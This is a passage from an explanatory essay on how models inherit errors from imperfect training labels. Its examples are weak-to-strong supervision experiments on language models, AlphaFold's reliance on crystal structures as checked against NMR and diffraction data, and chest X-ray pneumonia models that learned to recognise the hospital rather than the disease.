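The method depends on the student's early answers being better than the labels, because it reinforces those answers whether they are right or wrong. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. When the supervisor's answer was in the prompt, the average gap recovered was only 0.046, although a few tasks improved noticeably. The method also requires knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", because it sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch falls on each side.

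Burns and colleagues made the weak supervisor's answers harder to copy by adding random noise to its labels. The students then reproduced those answers less well but did not become more accurate. Standard ways of restraining a network, such as penalising large weights, gave no significant improvement either.

A model that copies label errors in its outputs may still hold the correct answer in its internal activations. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the activations of several versions of a model. The classifier's accuracy averaged 72% on the original model and 78% on the model after it had trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the flawed labels had apparently made the correct answers easier to extract, even though the model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than 78%.

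### How many of the errors were copied?

In Zack M. Davis's *and all the shoggoths merely players* (2024), a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the more optimistic character cites the result with 20 noisy labels per correct digit and asks why biased human ratings shouldn't likewise cause only a small loss of performance. The pessimist never answers, but a reader did in the comments by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that human raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best explanation of their ratings includes the errors.

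One commenter replied that Rolnick and colleagues and Burns and colleagues had found good performance despite biased labels. Another pointed out that in the noise experiment the right digit had always been at least as common as any wrong one, and that accuracy collapsed when the two were equally common. The first commenter objected that mislabelling a large minority of digits is also an error that is easy to describe, and that it had done little harm.

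The critic of the noise experiment has the better argument here. The experiment scored only the network's top answer, so it could not reveal a minority error even if the network had learned exactly how often that error occurs. A third commenter noticed that accuracy fell somewhat as noise increased, although the right label was still the most common, which seems to contradict this explanation. The fall is probably due to limited data, since Rolnick and colleagues found that networks reached similar accuracy at different noise levels once they had enough correct labels.

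The argument about Burns and colleagues relied on a rough calculation from their graphs. The critic considered a supervisor that is right on 60% of questions. When the supervisor is right, the student agrees about 90% of the time, so it makes its own mistakes on about 6% of all questions. When the supervisor is wrong, a mid-range student agrees about 70% of the time, so it repeats the supervisor's mistakes on another 28%. The student is therefore wrong on about 34% of questions, and the critic attributed 28 of those 34 points to copying and concluded that copied errors were already the main limit on the student's accuracy.

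A commenter replied that two models can make the same mistake without either copying the other, because some questions are hard for both and similar models have similar weaknesses. If the student would have got a question wrong even after training on correct labels, the supervisor's label didn't cause the error. The commenter also noted that when the student and supervisor were about the same size, they gave very similar answers, as one would expect without any copying. But the commenter still thought the appendix experiments were the strongest reason to doubt that the optimistic results would carry over to human supervision.

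The published totals can narrow the range. Suppose the student would have scored 82% with correct labels, the average that Burns and colleagues report for a group of their language tasks. Even if the supervisor also got every question in the remaining 18% wrong, those questions would account for only 18 of the 28 points of shared error, so the labels would be responsible for between 10 and 28 points. If the student's own mistakes were independent of the supervisor's, about 7 of the 28 points would have occurred anyway, and the labels would account for about 21.

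So 28 is an upper limit, but copying was probably still substantial. The overall effect of the weak labels is easier to estimate. The student was wrong on 34% of questions instead of 18%, so training on weak labels raised its error rate by about 16 points. These figures also give a gap recovered of 27%, close to the 25% that Burns and colleagues report for their smallest supervisor and largest student, so the critic's readings of the graphs are at least consistent with the published results. A precise answer requires comparing the student, question by question, with the same model trained on correct labels.

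### Supervisors that make different mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, made this comparison with newer, openly available models. They paired supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained 12 pairs on 15 of the same language tasks using the confidence loss. They divided the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether the student model would have been right after training on correct labels.

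The most relevant questions here are those the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels would have got right. On these, students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 71.9% of the time and gave the supervisor's wrong answer the other 28.1%, since the tasks have only two possible answers. Most of those errors probably came from the labels, although two training runs of the same model also differ somewhat by chance. This percentage doesn't show how much copying occurred in the older experiments, because the models were closer in size and the confidence loss discourages copying. It does confirm that students inherit some of a real supervisor's errors and reject many others.

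The students also learned things from their supervisors that they did not learn from correct labels. On questions where the supervisor was right and the student trained on correct labels was wrong, students trained on weak labels were right 42.2% of the time. Accuracy with correct labels, the usual ceiling, is therefore not a strict limit. On average, the students began at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% with weak labels and 86.3% with correct ones. A model that gave every correct answer from either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels would have reached 89.2%.

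Goel and colleagues expected students to gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own. To test this, they measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 80% of two-answer questions would agree 68% of the time, because both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree 84% of the time, their similarity is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. (The full measure also takes into account how confident each model is.)

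Gains were smaller when the supervisor and the untrained student were more similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation shrank to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, so much of it reflected differences in accuracy. The modest relationship that remained fits Li and Cai's argument that a supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine its value to a student. But Goel and colleagues did not vary similarity while holding everything else constant, so they can't say whether similarity caused the smaller gains.

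When Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, the judges gave higher scores to models that shared their mistakes, even after accounting for the judged models' accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, using several models as raters will give less protection, because their errors will cancel less often.

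### When the supervisor has learned a shortcut

A supervisor can learn a shortcut from correct labels and then pass it on to the student through wrong labels. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds are pictured against water and most land birds against land, so a weak supervisor trained on it may rely partly on the background. When that supervisor labels new pictures, its mistakes fall mainly on birds in unusual settings, so the errors the student receives are tied to a visible feature, the background.

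*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what happens when the proportion of unusual pictures differs between the supervisor's training data and the student's. It develops the theory for a simple regression problem and tests it on four image datasets with several pretrained vision models, training only the final classifier. Students improved most reliably on their supervisors when the two proportions were equal. In the theory, the improvement shrinks with the square of the difference between the proportions, and a student can fail to beat its supervisor however many pictures it sees.

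When the supervisor had learned from very unbalanced data, giving the student a more balanced set of pictures reduced its improvement, contrary to the usual advice to balance training data. This is probably because the added pictures are the ones the supervisor labels worst. A balanced dataset helped when the supervisor had also learned from balanced data.

Liu, Dong and Lei then trained the student again, using only the examples it was most confident about and a loss that puts less weight on labels that strongly conflict with the student's predictions. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. For unbalanced supervisors, part of the benefit came from discarding unusual pictures, many of which had unreliable labels. The method doesn't require knowing which pictures are unusual. But if a student is confidently wrong about a whole group, selecting by confidence will keep those errors.

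### Learning which labels to trust

Another approach is to remove the supervisor's wrong labels before training. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident in. This helped when the supervisor's accuracy was about 60%, but not once it reached 70% to 80%.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got better results by using a small network to estimate, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each of the supervisor's answers was correct. They trained this network on one dataset with correct labels, then used it to score the supervisor's answers on other datasets. The student trained only on the highest-scoring answers. For general-knowledge questions, about 98% of these answers were correct.

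The experiments used two families of open models, OLMo2 and Qwen3, with the smallest model in each as the supervisor. The OLMo2 supervisor was right on 43.1% of general-knowledge questions and the Qwen3 supervisor on 52.6%. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of their students.

| Student | Before training | All kinds of weak label | Trusted weak labels only | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
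| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

The column for all kinds of weak label is close to a repeat of the original experiment on newer models. Every student improved, even though around half of its labels were wrong. But weak labels gave the largest OLMo2 student only 12% of the improvement that correct labels gave, compared with 48% for the 7-billion-parameter student. The Qwen3 family showed no such decline, and its largest student got 87% of the improvement. So larger students don't necessarily benefit more from weak labels, despite the earlier finding that they copy fewer errors. These models are small and well behind the best models of late 2026.

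The performance gap recovered also has a weakness, because it includes accuracy the student had before training. The largest OLMo2 student recovers 0.83 of the gap after training on unfiltered weak labels, but it would score 0.81 with no training because it was already far more accurate than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's accuracy. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, part of the gap recovered on the language tasks may also reflect knowledge that the largest students could have shown with a simple prompt.

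Filtering made less difference in mathematics, where the supervisor solved only about 4% of the competition problems used for testing. Training on unfiltered labels raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's score from 18.9% to 26.0%, compared with 26.6% for trusted labels and 27.4% for correct ones. The filter also worked poorly when Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one type of task and applied it to another, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Training the filter requires examples where the supervisor is already known to be right or wrong, so a similar filter for human raters would need gold labels for some of their judgements.

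## Protein structures learned from crystals

Unlike with deliberately corrupted labels, usually nobody knows in advance which real measurements are wrong. But scientists can sometimes measure the same thing by a very different method and compare the results. Protein structure is a good example.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its function depends largely on that shape. AlphaFold, a model built by the company DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence. (In this section, "AlphaFold" without a number means the second version, from 2020.) AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures. Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024) acknowledge in *AlphaFold two years on* that most of this training data came from crystals. The quantity here is the protein's shape in solution or in a living cell, because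 that is mainly what biologists want to know. The label is an atomic model of the protein packed into a crystal, which is usually very cold.

### From a crystal to a label

*Growing the crystal.* A crystallographer first gets many copies of the protein to pack into a regular lattice. Each copy touches its neighbours, and these crystal contacts can bend flexible loops or hold them still. *Using multiple computer-predicted structures as molecular replacement models* (2025) describes an example in LCB2, a small protein designed to block the coronavirus. A hydrogen bond between one of LCB2's loops and the neighbouring molecule apparently stretches the loop.

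The crystallographer then usually cools the crystal to about 100 K (−173 °C). *PEGASUS*, a 2025 paper on protein flexibility, reports that over 85% of high-resolution crystal structures come from data collected at such temperatures. Cooling particularly affects side chains, the groups of atoms that branch off the protein's main chain. *Some Like It Hot*, a study of a heat-loving microbe's protein, cites a finding by Fraser and colleagues that cooling changes the mix of positions adopted by more than 35% of side chains. *Cryo2RT* suggests that cooling may do this by favouring one of several shapes that the protein moves between when warm.

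*Recording the diffraction.* X-rays scatter off the crystal and produce a pattern of spots. A detector records how bright each spot is but not the phase of the scattered wave, meaning how its peaks line up with those of the other waves. Without phases, crystallographers can't calculate the electron density map, which shows where the atoms are. For 74% of the crystal structures in the archive, they took initial phases from a similar structure they already had. This method, called molecular replacement, can bias the map towards that earlier structure.

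The LCB2 researchers measured this bias by solving the same crystal six times, each time starting from a different program's prediction. The six final structures were within 0.25 Å of one another. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart.) But the positions of several side chains on the surface depended on the starting model, and each map on its own showed little or no sign of the alternatives. The researchers consider this bias mostly harmless, arguing that a starting model brings out a position only if the side chain really spends time there. The six structures together did fit the data better than any one of them, but a training set would normally contain only one of the six.

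*Fitting and refining.* Finally, the crystallographer builds an atomic model into the map, and software adjusts it to match the measured spots while keeping bond lengths and angles close to standard values. The bond lengths in the LCB2 structures typically differ from those values by 0.002 Å. The data were too coarse to determine them that precisely, so this part of the label comes almost entirely from the software's assumptions. The result is usually a single set of coordinates, though crystallographers can record two positions for a group of atoms when the map clearly shows both.

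*High-Affinity Nanobody Against the LEDGF PWWP Domain Inhibits Chromatin Binding In Vitro*, a 2026 study, used all these steps. The researchers added antifreeze to their crystals, cooled them in liquid nitrogen, collected data at 100 K, took phases from AlphaFold 3 predictions, and fitted and refined the structures.

AlphaFold learned only from the end product of this process, the deposited models. Thorn (2024), in *AI and Structural Biology*, points out that it was not trained on the experimental data, which differ from those models by 24% on average. That figure appears to be the usual measure of mismatch between predicted and observed diffraction, so it doesn't mean atoms are 24% out of place.

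Random error in atomic positions seems to be small. Three independently solved structures of the protein ubiquitin, all from the same type of crystal, differ by only 0.11 to 0.20 Å. Structures of the same protein with different packing or different bound molecules often differ by 0.5 to 1.0 Å or more. Most of the disagreement between labels therefore comes from the conditions in the crystal.

### Two explanations for a poor score

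AlphaFold became famous in 2020 at CASP14, a contest to predict unpublished protein structures. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, its median score was 92.4, and only 5 of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those five were parts of larger complexes, which AlphaFold was not designed to handle. The other two were proteins whose structures researchers had determined by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution near body temperature.

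Fowler and Williamson (2022), in *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*, give two explanations for disagreements between AlphaFold and NMR structures. One is that AlphaFold had learned how proteins look in crystals, which differs from how they look in solution. The other is that AlphaFold was right and the NMR structures were wrong.

The NMR structure of one of the two proteins, T1029, was wrong. It was calculated from a list of signals that left out many visible in the spectra. The corrected structure closely resembles AlphaFold's prediction, but this agreement is not independent evidence, because the researchers used the predictions to guide the new calculation. The original structure's poor fit to its own NMR data is more telling. By Fowler and Williamson's measure, 51% of the contest's predictions for this protein were better than the best original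 NMR model.

For the other protein, T1027, the NMR structure fits most of the data better than AlphaFold's prediction, but some signals fit only the prediction. A molecule can't have both structures at once, and later measurements indicated that the protein switches between shapes.

### Tests against solution data

NMR produces signals that show, for example, which hydrogen atoms in a protein are close together and how flexible each stretch of the chain is. Researchers calculate a set of models, typically 20, that fit those signals. The calculation can go wrong, as it did for T1029, so comparing a prediction with the signals is safer than comparing it with the models.

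Fowler and Williamson compared AlphaFold's predictions with NMR models for 904 human proteins, using a program called ANSURR. It estimates how rigid each part of a structure should be and checks this against the flexibility implied by the NMR signals. Scores run from 0 to 200. AlphaFold's predictions scored 28 points higher on average than the NMR models. They were ahead by at least 50 points for 30% of the proteins and behind by at least 50 for only 2%. The NMR models scored lower mainly because they lacked hydrogen bonds that hold the protein together, which made them too floppy. When Fowler and Williamson used only the best NMR model for each protein, AlphaFold's average lead fell to 2 points.

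ANSURR can't establish on its own that a structure is right. Tejero, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures*, found that some badly wrong contest entries scored about as well on it as the best ones. They therefore added a second measure, based on which hydrogen atoms are close together, and applied both to six small proteins that researchers had solved by both NMR and crystallography. On the new measure, AlphaFold's prediction fitted the NMR data better than the crystal structure did for four of the six proteins, and only slightly worse for the other two. A model that had only learned to reproduce crystal structures shouldn't fit the NMR data better than those structures do, though some of the margins were tiny.

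RpR324 is the most informative of the six proteins because its crystal and NMR structures differ noticeably. AlphaFold's prediction was 0.59 Å from the best NMR structure and 1.74 Å from the crystal structure. The crystal structure had been public since 2010, and AlphaFold's training data ran to April 2018, so AlphaFold could have memorised it but apparently did not. For the other five proteins, however, the prediction was closer to the crystal structure.

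Memorisation is a concern for any protein with a crystal structure in the training data. *Blind Assessment of Monomeric AlphaFold2 Protein Structure Models with Experimental NMR Data* (Li, Spaman and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using proteins with usable NMR data and no known relatives among the archive's crystal structures. Nine of 100 candidates qualified. For eight of them, AlphaFold's main chain differed from the NMR structure by 0.65 to 1.08 Å, which is within the uncertainty of the NMR structures. The ninth differed by 1.90 Å, and neither version fit the NMR data clearly better. These figures cover only the parts of each protein that both methods could determine precisely. Agreement was much worse over the full length of the chains.

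The blind test shows that AlphaFold can predict solution structures it has not seen. The test is weaker evidence that AlphaFold did not learn the effects of crystals, because all nine proteins are small, with at most 108 amino acids. If such proteins have nearly the same shape in a crystal as in solution, a model that predicted crystal structures perfectly would also pass.

Williams, Gagnon and Sachleben (2025), in *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures*, assembled a much larger set of 3,085 proteins and found that AlphaFold and the NMR structure disagree badly for a significant number of them. But few of the archived entries include the signals they needed, so they simulated those signals from the NMR structures, which they assumed to be correct. Their comparison therefore can't detect another case like T1029. They also discuss two proteins that AlphaFold is known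 to get wrong. One has a very unusual sequence, and AlphaFold's own confidence measures flagged that prediction as unreliable.

Kovalevskiy and colleagues at Google DeepMind review two studies that used chemical cross-linking inside cells, where conditions differ from those of a solution in a test tube. A cross-linker is a small molecule that ties together two amino acids that are near each other, so a correct structure has to place them within its reach. In human cells, confident AlphaFold predictions for proteins without an experimental structure were consistent with 92% of the links within a protein, compared with 89% to 99% for experimental structures. In the hair-like cilia of a single-celled organism, the figure for AlphaFold was 86.2%, and most violations were in low-confidence regions or between separately folded parts of a protein. These results support the overall folds, but a cross-link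 only limits how far apart two amino acids can be, so it would not reveal a side chain in the wrong position or a loop shifted by 1 Å.

### Tests against crystal data

Some scientists had suggested that AlphaFold's predictions might be better than the deposited structures, because deposited models are poorly defined in places. This could be true if AlphaFold had averaged away the quirks of individual crystals. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* by going back to the diffraction data. They calculated new density maps without using the deposited models and kept the 102 best. They took their initial phases from AlphaFold predictions, so any remaining bias in the maps should favour AlphaFold.

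The deposited models still fitted the maps far better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold. To judge how large AlphaFold's errors were, Terwilliger and colleagues also compared 926 pairs of crystal structures in which the same protein had packed in two different ways.

| Comparison | AlphaFold and a crystal structure | Two crystal forms of the same protein |
|---|---|---|
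| Median difference in the main chain | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| The same, after removing smooth distortions | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Side chains in clearly different positions | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains incompatible with the density map | 7% | 2% |

The second row shows that AlphaFold's main chain is about as accurate locally as another crystal structure. Its extra error comes from gradual bending across the whole protein and from misplacing large parts relative to one another.

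A rough calculation suggests that even if AlphaFold ignores distortions that the crystal causes, this explains only a small part of the 1.0 Å gap. Suppose every crystal form pushes a protein away from some common shape by a similar amount and in an unrelated direction. Two crystal structures would then differ by √2 times the distance of each from the common shape, so a difference of 0.6 Å puts each about 0.4 Å away. A model that had learned the common shape perfectly would be about 0.4 Å from a typical crystal structure, but AlphaFold is 1.0 Å away. The calculation is inexact because it treats medians as averages and because Terwilliger and colleagues chose their AlphaFold cases partly for being hard to solve. The side-chain comparison supports the same conclusion. It left out every amino acid close to a neighbouring molecule, so direct contacts can't account for the 20% of side chains in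 different positions.

AlphaFold therefore makes substantial errors that did not come from its labels. Terwilliger and colleagues can't tell how much of its error did come from them, because they used crystals as the standard. If AlphaFold had learned to place a side chain where it sits in cold crystals, they would have counted that as correct.

### Which crystal errors average out

AlphaFold receives a protein's sequence and an alignment of similar sequences, mostly from other species. Its inputs don't include how the protein packed in the crystal, how cold the crystal was or what was bound to the protein. The theory of inherited error implies that such a model learns only the average error among cases with similar inputs.

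On this account, errors from crystal contacts should largely disappear, because a protein can pack in several ways, its relatives pack in others, and each arrangement pushes on different loops. LCB2 fits this explanation. The clearest difference between its crystal structure and the predictions is the stretched loop, which none of the six programs predicted, including AlphaFold 3. The researchers conclude that the predictions and the crystal structure may both be right, because prediction programs don't account for crystal contacts. However, they did not measure the loop in solution. AlphaFold 3's training data also did not include the LCB2 crystal structure, so its failure to predict one contact in a new crystal doesn't prove that the thousands of contacts in its training data had no effect on its predictions.

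There are also reasons to expect the averaging to be incomplete. A protein's sequence affects which parts of its surface stick together, so it carries some information about packing. Many proteins have few close relatives in the archive, which leaves little to average over. And although contacts push in different directions, they all tend to restrict movement.

Cooling is different because it affects nearly all the labels. If cold consistently favours one position for a side chain, a model trained on these structures should predict side chains as they are at 100 K. This is an inference that the comparisons described above don't test. A direct test would compare AlphaFold's predicted side chains with cold and room-temperature structures of the same proteins to see which they match.

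Some effects of cooling may be less regular. *Multi-Temperature Crystallography of S-Adenosylmethionine Decarboxylase Observes Dynamic Loop Motions*, a 2025 study of an enzyme, found a loop at 100 K in a position that no earlier structure had shown, even those from similar crystals at the same temperature. The researchers could not explain the difference. Errors like this could average out even though cooling causes them.

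AlphaFold's output does look averaged in one respect. In the sample that Terwilliger and colleagues studied, only 0.2% of the side chains AlphaFold predicted were in highly unusual positions, compared with 1.5% in the deposited models. Some of the unusual positions in the deposited models are probably crystallographers' mistakes, and others are probably real.

AlphaFold itself is a new shared influence on the labels. The LCB2 paper counted 224 structures in the archive that crystallographers had solved with AlphaFold's help by early summer 2023, 911 a year later and 2,142 by 2025. Where a side chain has several real positions, the starting model can determine which one the crystallographer records. Future models trained on these structures may therefore also learn some of AlphaFold's tendencies.

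### What did carry over

The clearest inherited fault is a preference for one fixed shape. Some proteins switch between two quite different folds. *Memorization Bias Impacts Modeling of Alternative Conformational States* describes work by Porter and colleagues on such proteins for which only one fold was available for training. They combined more than 280,000 predictions from several implementations of AlphaFold 2 and 3 and found the other fold for only 35% of the proteins. Lazou and colleagues studied 16 proteins with a binding site that is sometimes hidden, and AlphaFold produced both the open and the closed form for 6 of them.

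Part of this comes from AlphaFold's design, since DeepMind built it to predict one shape per sequence. Bryant and Noé tested the influence of the labels more directly. They took proteins that the archive records in two shapes and trained a new network, Cfold, with one of the two withheld. Cfold predicted over half of the withheld shapes accurately. For the rest, it was biased towards the shape it had trained on. A model can therefore sometimes predict a shape that was missing from its labels, probably from patterns in related sequences, but not reliably.

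AlphaFold also handles partial flexibility poorly. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, and low scores are a good sign that a region has no fixed structure. But many regions are only partly flexible. In T1027, AlphaFold left one stretch completely disordered although the NMR data suggest that it forms a helix most of the time. It folded another stretch into a loose sheet that the data suggest is there only some of the time. Across the 904 human proteins, Fowler and Williamson found no correlation between AlphaFold's average confidence and how well its structure matched the NMR data. They found a weak correlation when they left out the poorly defined regions.

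The training data may explain this. AlphaFold learned its confidence score by estimating how closely its prediction would match the deposited structure, and a single set of coordinates contains little information about how often a loop moves. The score predicts that match reasonably well. Terwilliger and colleagues found a median error of 0.6 Å where confidence was above 90 and 3.5 Å where it was below 70. Even above 90, about 10% of amino acids were more than 2 Å from their position in the crystal.

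Which proteins crystallise may also affect AlphaFold's predictions. Fowler and Williamson describe a helix in a cell-surface receptor that has a break in solution, but AlphaFold predicted, with low confidence, that it was unbroken. They speculate that broken helices are rare in the training data because such helices are hard to crystallise or because crystals straighten them.

### Fitting predictions to new measurements

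AlphaFold can also err when a protein changes shape on binding a drug or another molecule. The archive contains both bound and unbound structures, but AlphaFold's input doesn't specify which to predict. For the human enzyme c-Abl, it predicts the active form, although a crystal of the enzyme bound to one drug shows the inactive form. AlphaFold 3 accepts other molecules as input, which removes this ambiguity, but the prediction can still be wrong.

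ROCKET approaches the problem by giving AlphaFold experimental data at the time of prediction. Fadini, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold as a Prior*, first described it in a preprint, and the final version appeared in April 2026. It works in five steps:

1. OpenFold, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold, predicts a structure from the sequence and its alignment.
2. ROCKET positions this structure within the experimental data, which can come from a crystal or from cryo-electron microscopy, a method that images frozen molecules.
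3. It calculates the data that the structure would produce and how well they agree with the real measurements.
4. It makes small changes to the numbers that summarise the alignment, in whichever direction improves the agreement, and predicts again. This step repeats many times, and OpenFold's own weights stay the same.
5. Conventional refinement software tidies up the result.

On 27 crystal datasets from after AlphaFold's training period, ROCKET brought all but one prediction closer to the experimental structure. For the ten worst predictions, the average error fell by 0.47 Å. ROCKET also recovered the inactive form of c-Abl. An older method, which alternates between prediction and rebuilding, did about as well on the 27 datasets but could not make such large changes in shape.

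ROCKET is most useful when the data are blurry. Fadini and colleagues used it to model a protein filament from the coat of a bird's egg, from a map with a resolution of only 8.6 Å. They later obtained a sharper map at 4.6 Å. ROCKET's model had a correlation of 0.67 with the new map, compared with 0.29 for the original prediction, so the details it added were largely real.

Fadini and colleagues also tested whether AlphaFold could find the right shape without new data. They used the same procedure to maximise AlphaFold's confidence instead of the fit to experimental data, and this failed to improve the predictions in every case they studied. A model's confidence can't show which of several plausible shapes is present in a given sample.

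ROCKET can get stuck on a shape that fits the data less well than the correct one. In one series of increasingly blurry maps, it found a large movement of the protein GroEL at 4.9 Å but missed it at 6.8 Å. It also handles only one protein chain at a time. One objection, in a PREreview review of the preprint, was that some of the improvement might come from the conventional refinement in the last step. Results in the final paper answer much of that objection for crystals. ROCKET's crystal structures beat conventional refinement alone in all but two of the 27 cases, on a measure that uses data held back from the fitting.

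ROCKET corrects AlphaFold's predictions towards the specimen the researchers measured. If that was a cold crystal, the corrected structure will match that crystal more closely, including its contacts. Cryo-electron microscopy avoids the crystal but also uses temperatures near 100 K. Getting closer to the protein's shape in solution would require data measured there, and Fadini and colleagues suggest that a future version could use NMR measurements.

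## Medical images labelled by radiologists and hospital records

Radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question about one patient, whereas crystallographers set out to record a protein's shape, even if cold and crystal packing distort it. Researchers turn the radiologists' reports into labels for training data, often years later. The quantity they want to measure is usually whether the patient has a particular disease.

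### From patient to label

Doctors order chest X-rays, so a hospital's archive contains images of many people who were already suspected of being ill. Patients who are well enough go to the radiology department. For the others, staff bring a portable machine to the bed, and it usually takes the picture from the front of the chest instead of the back. The technician also puts a small marker in the corner of the frame to show left or right. The image therefore contains hints about where the patient was and how ill the staff thought they were.

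The radiologist then reads the image, often knowing something of the patient's history. An X-ray alone can't establish pneumonia, because the diagnosis also requires matching symptoms. Radiologists differ in how sure they need to be before they mention it, and they also leave out some findings. For example, a report on an intensive care patient with pneumonia may say only that the breathing tube is in the right place, because the treating doctors already know about the pneumonia.

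Finally, software turns the report into a label. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) did this for 108,948 X-rays from the hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their program searched each report for the names of eight diseases and discarded any mention that the radiologist had negated or expressed as uncertain. It marked a report as normal if it found no disease. A later version, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images and 14 labels.

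Wang and colleagues had no gold-standard labels for their own images, so they tested the program on reports from Indiana that people had already annotated. Overall, 90% of the findings it reported were correct, and it found 91% of those present. It did worse on some diseases. Only 66% of its pneumonia labels were correct, and it missed 60% of masses. Because the test did not involve looking at the X-rays, even a perfect score would have shown only that the program read reports as a person would.

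The radiologist Oakden-Rayner examined the images in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). For most findings, the share of positive labels that matched the image was 10% to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation had suggested. The labelling program confused emphysema, a form of lung damage, with "subcutaneous emphysema", which is air trapped under the skin. Many of the images labelled as pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, also showed the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A model could learn to detect the drain and then miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

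In another check, described in *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* (2020), three physicians each reviewed 100 of the NIH images and judged the labels correct for 65%, 75% and 84% of them. A radiologist reviewed 200 images twice and judged the labels correct for 67.5% and 65%. The results were not much better for *CheXpert* (2019), a set of 224,316 X-rays whose labelling software can also record a finding as uncertain. The physicians judged its labels correct for 61% to 77% of the images they reviewed, and the radiologist for 81% and 77%.

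Some of these errors are predictable from the image. Air under the skin is easy to see on an X-ray, so a model can learn to call it emphysema. But if the software misreads an awkwardly worded sentence, the image contains no sign of the error.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Labelling practices and patients differ between hospitals, so a model can predict labels better by using signs of where an X-ray came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with a pneumonia label higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

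The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each of the two hospitals separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined AUC can be higher than both because pneumonia labels were much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2%).

Suppose we draw one X-ray with a pneumonia label and one without at random from the combined test set. By a rough calculation from these rates, the first will come from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 73% of the time. A model that can identify the hospital can rank all of those pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

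They confirmed the explanation by choosing training sets that differed only in each hospital's pneumonia rate. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
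| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the label was equally common at each training hospital, knowing the hospital didn't help predict the label, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it scored at the training hospitals and the worse it scored elsewhere.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there had a pneumonia label. Training on both hospitals may also have helped. In the original data, the network trained on both scored higher in Indiana than the one trained only on the NIH (0.725) or only on Mount Sinai (0.756), although the margins of error overlap. It may therefore still have been the best of the three to use, even though its score on X-rays from its training hospitals was misleading.

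An earlier version of the paper, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, describes how Zech and colleagues looked for the cue by training another network to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced it often highlighted the metal token that marks left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because the network could use many other parts of the image. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of them, on average. They suspect it was detecting small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

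A network also identified which department of Mount Sinai had taken a portable X-ray, without error on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the department was useful for predicting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues learned only after going through the images by hand that the two departments had machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed.

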